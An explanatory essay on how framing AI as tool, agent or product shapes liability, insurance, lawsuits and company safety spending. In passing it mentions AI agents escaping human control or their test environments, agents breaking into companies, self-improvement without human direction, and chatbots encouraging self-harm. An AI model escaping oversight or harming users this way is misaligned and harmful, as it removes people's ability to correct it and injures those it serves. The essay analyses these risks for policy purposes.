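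The rifle comparison also has a weakness that helps the Pentagon's case. An AI company may be able to change a model its customers depend on, which a rifle maker can't do with a rifle it has sold. OpenAI used this kind of power over people with AI companions when it withdrew GPT-4o, but the Pentagon could respond to such a change by excluding the supplier from its contracts.

### Which humans should be in control?

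On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned of AI that could improve itself without human direction. He wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, with four aims:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
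- Governments and the public should know about the risks, and developers should report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks.
- The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham's call is mostly based on the agent framing. Countries don't need to agree that humans must keep control of spreadsheets, because a spreadsheet can't escape human control. Singapore also expects people who supervise agents to detect problems and step in. The fourth aim is closer to the tool framing, since it treats AI as something that good or bad people can use. None of the four aims deals with companions, although a chatbot could do exactly what its user wanted every evening and still leave that person more isolated.

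Calling an AI system an agent makes controlling it sound urgent but doesn't make control possible. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If the institute is right, a stop button and a trained supervisor are useful precautions but can't guarantee control.

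Burnham's principle also doesn't settle which humans should be in control. Hegseth and Anthropic could both have endorsed it in February while disagreeing about who should set the limits on Claude. Burnham wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape AI's future, so on this point he is closer to the Pentagon. He also wants independent experts to check developers, but none of his four aims limits what governments may do with AI.

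## Does the framing change how much companies spend on safety?

The framing probably does affect safety spending, though indirectly. It influences who people expect to pay when an AI system causes harm, and a company has more reason to prevent harm that it expects to pay for. Studies of manufacturers and medical-device makers show that liability changes what companies develop. Some companies made safer products, while others stopped supplying a market. None of these studies measured an AI company's safety budget or compared one framing with another, so the conclusion about AI rests on reasoning from other industries and a small amount of evidence about AI companies.

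### When does a precaution pay?

Economists treat safety spending as a choice between two costs. Suppose a company spends x on safety. The chance of harm is then p(x), the harm would cost everyone affected a total of H, and the company expects to bear a share s of that cost. It chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

x + s·p(x)·H

The first term is the cost of the precautions, and the second is what the company expects to pay for harm. Framing affects s, which is low if people regard a chatbot as a tool and blame the user, and high if they regard it as a defective product and blame the maker.

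For example, suppose a company could spend $3 million on testing that would cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1%. The expected harm would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so society would save more than the testing cost. But the company would save only its own share, s, of that $5 million, which would exceed the cost only if s is above 0.6.

| Share the company expects to bear | Its expected cost without the testing | Its expected cost with the testing | What it does |
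|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (users blamed) | $2 million | $4 million | Declines |
| 0.6 | $6 million | $6 million | Gains nothing either way |
| 0.9 (maker blamed) | $9 million | $7.5 million | Spends |

More safety spending isn't always better. Viscusi explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that a company bears the full cost of a harm if damages equal that harm. He adds that risk is at its efficient level, which is rarely zero, when the benefit of a little more safety equals its cost. Suppose a second round of testing would cost another $3 million and cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce expected harm by only $2.5 million, so even a company with s = 1 should decline.

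The type of liability also matters, and the table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, if a court would accept the testing as reasonable care, the company can spend $3 million on it and owe nothing, or skip it and expect to pay s × $10 million, so it pays for the testing whenever s is above 0.3. Negligence can give a company a stronger reason than strict liability does to take precautions that courts know about, but little reason to develop new ones that no court would think to require.

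It can be reasonable to leave some of the cost with users. The man in the missed-flight example could have stopped the false email by spending less than a minute reading it. If he expects to pay for such mistakes, he has a reason to check. But only the developer can retrain the model to stop inventing doctors for every user.

### Why a larger share may not be enough

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a start-up with $50 million is legally responsible for 90% of the $500 million harm. It would owe $450 million but could lose only $50 million before going bankrupt. Halving the risk from 2% to 1% is therefore worth only $500,000 to the start-up, so it won't spend $3 million to do that.

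Large AI companies have the same problem with larger harms. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share filing, says Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. If Anthropic caused a $1 trillion catastrophe and had to pay from that money, it could cover about 13% of the harm. Removing a 1% chance of the catastrophe would be worth $10 billion to society but only $1.31 billion to Anthropic. That would still justify a lot of safety work, but calling the system a product instead of a tool wouldn't close the gap. Liability is therefore least adequate for the catastrophes that safety researchers fear from AI agents.

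Competition can also make a precaution too expensive. If the $3 million of testing delays a launch and loses the company $10 million in sales, the total cost is $13 million, while the company can save at most $5 million even if it bears all the harm. Anthropic warned investors that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. A liability rule that covers every competitor would reduce this pressure by giving rivals the same reason to test, but it would not affect rivals the courts couldn't reach.

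Reputation and regulation can make a company careful even when s is low. If the $500 million harm would also cost the company $250 million in lost sales, a company with s = 0.2 would save 1% of $350 million, or $3.5 million, and would pay for the testing. Governments can require a precaution regardless of who pays for accidents, as Congress did for cars in 1966. Polinsky and Shavell (2009), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that these two pressures may explain why researchers had not found that product liability significantly improved safety. They conclude that the benefits of product liability appear smaller than its costs.

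Their argument applies better to some AI harms than to others. A parent who reads that a chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm may cancel the subscription. Customers are less likely to leave because an agent broke into a company they have never heard of, and they won't react to a harm that nobody notices, such as someone's slow withdrawal from her family.

### What liability did in other industries

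*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993), the best-known study of liability and investment, compared American manufacturers. It found that higher liability costs went with more product innovation when those costs were low to moderate, but with less when they were very high. For the average company, liability raised the intensity of research and development by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. But research spending isn't the same as safety spending. The study also compared different companies over the same period, so something else about those with high liability costs might explain part of the difference.

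Two studies by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo show in more detail how companies respond. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines 45 leading medical-device makers between 1995 and 2020. During a large lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of the same type. Their competitors' applications also fell, but by less. The companies didn't cut back on other types of device or on patenting, and new products returned soon after the litigation ended. Devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones.

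In these results, the lawsuits were followed by safer devices, but patients had to wait for new ones. Legal advice may be one reason for the delay. Lawyers recommend careful thought before changing a product during a case, because a plaintiff may be able to use the redesign as evidence that the original was defective. This can give a company a reason to postpone the improvement that the lawsuit is about.

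In the other study, liability drove companies out of a market. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and many patients sued DuPont instead, because it had supplied the polymer and had money. Other suppliers of polymers and silicone feared being sued and began to withdraw from the implant business. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patenting of medical implants then fell by 36% compared with other medical devices. The study excluded jaw and breast implants, the two types at the centre of the lawsuits, so the fall occurred in products, such as heart valves, that had not caused the problem. Patenting by American firms also fell compared with patenting by foreign firms, which could buy materials elsewhere. The suppliers' own innovation did not suffer, since implants were a small part of their business.

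In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't compare this with any benefit from fewer faulty implants. Two earlier large studies, one by Viscusi and Moore and one by Galasso and Luo, found that more liability tended to increase innovation.

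Galasso and Luo still think that what happened with implants could happen in other industries, including AI. The AI industry's structure does look similar. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of 30 prominent agents relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. If a small company sold a romantic chatbot built on one of these models, several users were harmed, and the company went bankrupt, the users' lawyers would have good reason to sue the model's developer, as Vitek's patients sued DuPont. If companion apps bring in little of its income, the developer may stop supplying them rather than pay to make them safer. Whether that would be a success depends partly on how much good the other companion apps were doing.

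The comparison is weaker for agents. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves sell agents and expect to earn a great deal from them, so withdrawing would be much harder for them than it was for DuPont.

### Insurers and AI

A company with insurance can pass the cost of its share of a harm to the insurer. If it has full cover, it has less reason to be careful, unless the insurer charges careful customers less or refuses careless ones. Insurers' decisions about AI therefore affect who has a reason to spend on safety.

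Until recently, ordinary business insurance policies covered many AI losses because they did not mention AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that this is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording for most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage under cover for a company's products and completed work.

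Suppose a bakery's website chatbot tells a customer that a cake contains no nuts, and the customer has an allergic reaction and sues. Under a policy with the broadest exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay because the injury arose out of generative AI. The exclusion covers any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, whether the bakery thinks of it as a tool or an agent, so insurers can deal with AI without choosing a framing.

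*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use these exclusions or their own versions by April 2026. It also reports 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. These records come from state filings and do not show how many policies carry the exclusions. Jergler wrote in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using them until customers began renewing. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

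Insurers have reason to be cautious about AI. A careless worker might pass one faulty part, but Lyons points out that a badly adjusted AI inspection system can pass a whole production run and cause thousands of identical claims at once. Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on. They had a similar problem with hacking twenty years ago, and they responded by excluding it from ordinary policies and building a large market in separate cyber insurance. If the same happens with AI, insurers could offer lower prices to businesses that test their systems, which would encourage precaution more directly than a lawsuit years later.

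For now, the exclusions mostly increase the share borne by businesses that use AI rather than by its developers. The bakery can't retrain the model, but it can restrict the chatbot to questions about opening hours or demand that the supplier promise to cover the excluded claims. If enough customers demanded such a promise, developers would have a reason to spend more on accuracy, but a single bakery has little bargaining power.

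Developers have trouble getting insurance of their own. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one person told the newspaper the figure was significantly lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the amount fell far short of the possible claims. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. A company that pays claims from its own funds has more reason to prevent harm than one whose insurer pays. But many of the largest claims come from copyright owners, and setting money aside for those claims doesn't make a chatbot safer.

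Companies may be unable to insure against the worst cases at any price. Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Changes after the lawsuits

AI companies have changed their products after being sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. In October 2025 Character.AI announced it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. That was a year after Megan Garcia sued, and five months after Judge Conway let most of her case continue.

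The order of events fits the economic model. Neither company had lost at trial, but a company acts on what it expects to pay, and Judge Conway's decision gave Character.AI reason to expect to pay more. The changes also addressed the harm the families had complained about. Unlike the device makers, the two companies made changes before their cases ended, perhaps because software is quick to change and every month of delay could lead to another plaintiff.

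But timing alone can't show that liability was the cause. California enacted its companion law in October 2025, and Senator Hawley introduced the GUARD Act the same month, so both companies could see new rules coming. The deaths had also brought them bad publicity, which could have driven away customers whatever the courts decided. The companies may also have learned from the cases how their products failed and wanted to fix them. A better test would compare features cited in lawsuits with equally risky ones that weren't, or companies facing suits with similar companies that nobody had sued.

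A further difficulty with lawsuits over companions is that the harmful feature may also be the profitable one. Suppose a companion app makes $8 million a year from late-night messages that keep lonely people talking, and these messages cause $5 million of expected harm. Even if the company paid for all the harm, it would still profit from sending them. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, discusses two legal responses in TechRadar's *‘Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool’*. Courts could treat emotional dependence as a product defect and hold developers liable for it. They could also use the doctrine of unjust enrichment, which in some circumstances lets a court take away profits that a company made unfairly at people's expense. In this example, only unjust enrichment would remove the company's reason to send the messages. A judge would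 still have to separate the unfair profit from what people willingly paid for companionship they enjoyed.

### What developers disclose about safety

Most developers of agents publish few safety results, which is some evidence that framing products as agents does not make companies much more careful. Staufer and colleagues examined public information about their 30 agents up to the end of 2025, before Muse and Dots existed, and gave the developers four weeks to correct it. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself instead of the underlying model.

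Claude Code was the only agent with all eight kinds of information, while Moonshot AI and Manus provided one kind each. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was as independent as any agent in the index, yet the researchers found no safety evaluation of it. Perplexity argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a web page for someone, and used this to justify ignoring the files in which website owners list pages that automated programs should leave alone.

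An empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing, since some companies test privately, and even a long safety document shows little about how much it cost. But secrecy can affect spending by making lawsuits less likely. Between 1999 and 2019, the American medical device regulator kept some reports of problems with 100 types of device in a database that it did not disclose to the public. Galasso and Luo used this gap in disclosure to show that public information about problems significantly affected the likelihood of lawsuits. An injured person who can't find out that an AI agent has failed before will struggle to show that its developer should have expected the failure. The developer's share of the cost then stays low, even if everyone agrees that the agent is a product and that its maker should pay.

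### Child protection or control of agents?

A framing may affect what companies spend safety money on more than how much they spend. Suppose a company has one spare team, which could spend the year either on age checks and crisis support, preventing $4 million of expected harm, or on stopping agents from leaving their test environment, preventing $6 million. If courts have begun to hold the company responsible for harm to children, it might expect to pay for 90% of the first harm and only 30% of the second. Age checks would then save it $3.6 million and containment $1.8 million, so it would choose age checks even though containment would prevent more harm. If Congress passed one of the proposals to make developers liable for their agents' break-ins, and the company came to expect to pay for 80% of that harm, containment would save it $4.8 million and the company would choose containment instead.

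What companies publish about safety varies with the kind of product, though liability is only one possible reason. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concentrated on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. Companies that sell agents for office work mostly treated safety as data security and compliance with standards, which is what their business customers ask about. Companies whose customers build their own agents often left safeguards to those customers. HubSpot, for example, lets a business decide whether its agent needs approval before acting. This fits the tool framing, but the business can't inspect the model its agent runs on.

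Frontier companies' attention to autonomy also counts against a purely financial explanation. They were publishing tests for catastrophic risks before any court had made them pay for harm caused by a rogue agent. They may have done so because of their employees' beliefs, concern for their reputation or the hope of influencing regulation, and the formula's share of compensation doesn't capture any of these motives.

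Budgets would be better evidence than published documents, but little is public. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers about a week at one company and leaves out salaries, which may be the main cost of protecting children. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the division of computing power as something the public should be able to track. If several developers published such figures every year, with child protection and the control of agents listed separately, researchers could check whether either rose after a court decided who had to pay.
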